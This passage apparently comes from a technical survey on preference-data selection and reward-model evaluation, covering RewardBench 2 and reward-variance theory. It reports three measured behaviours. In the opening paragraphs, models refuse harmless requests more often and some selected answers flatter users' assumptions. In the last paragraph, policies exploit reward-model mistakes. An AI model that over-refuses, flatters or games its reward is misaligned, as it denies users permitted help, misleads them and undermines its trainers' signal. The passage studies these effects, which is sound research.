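The models trained on examples selected by loss and by quality had task scores within 0.8 points of each other and win rates within 1.4 points, but one refused 77% of harmful requests and the other 85%. The model trained on high-quality examples also refused harmless requests 50% more often than the model trained on random ones.

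The selected examples help explain these changes. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality rule's selection as in the full collection, and answers with signs of refusal were 1.47 times as common. In the loss rule's selection, answers that agreed with the user's assumptions were 1.31 times as common as in the full collection. The "balanced traits" rule starts from the quality score but penalizes selections whose mix of such traits differs from the full collection's. It kept nearly all of the task gain with much smaller changes in behavior.

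Balancing in this way preserves the patterns in the original collection, including any bad ones. Selecting preference pairs could cause similar shifts, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this. Their method of measuring refusals, length and flattery separately would work just as well after DPO.

### Reward-model accuracy

Many studies judge a dataset by the accuracy of a reward model trained on it, without training a policy. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench correlated with worse results in reinforcement learning.

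A harder benchmark better predicted how well reward models pick the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model four responses to most prompts, only one of them correct. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of a model's picks correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

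Results differed with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy's average benchmark score was 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, reasonably accurate | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
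| Built on Tülu 3, poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on pairs with different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Of the three poor reward models, only the least accurate made the policy worse, and the other two left it at 54.2 and 56.4. Among the models in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference above a score of about 50. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The three most accurate reward models, which started from a different model than the policy, barely improved it. A dataset that raises reward-model accuracy by several points may therefore not change the final policy.

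Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model ranks all the policy's likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards, the policy has little reason to change. The relevant quantity is the variance of the rewards for the policy's own responses to a prompt:

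$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

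Their experiments tested this by treating ArmoRM's rewards as the truth and training five reward models on different preference datasets. The datasets varied in the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself, with the other pairs taken from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses as ArmoRM did, but with smaller differences between their rewards. All rewards were on a common scale.

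| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

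Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own responses were poor at improving the policy. A developer who compared the five datasets by accuracy on UltraFeedback would nevertheless choose the one without on-policy pairs. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the compressed one, which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, lowers the correlation with accuracy.

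Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had learned to exploit their mistakes. In a further test with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. The best of the four also depended on the policy, so Razin and colleagues recommend evaluating a reward model together with the policy it will train.
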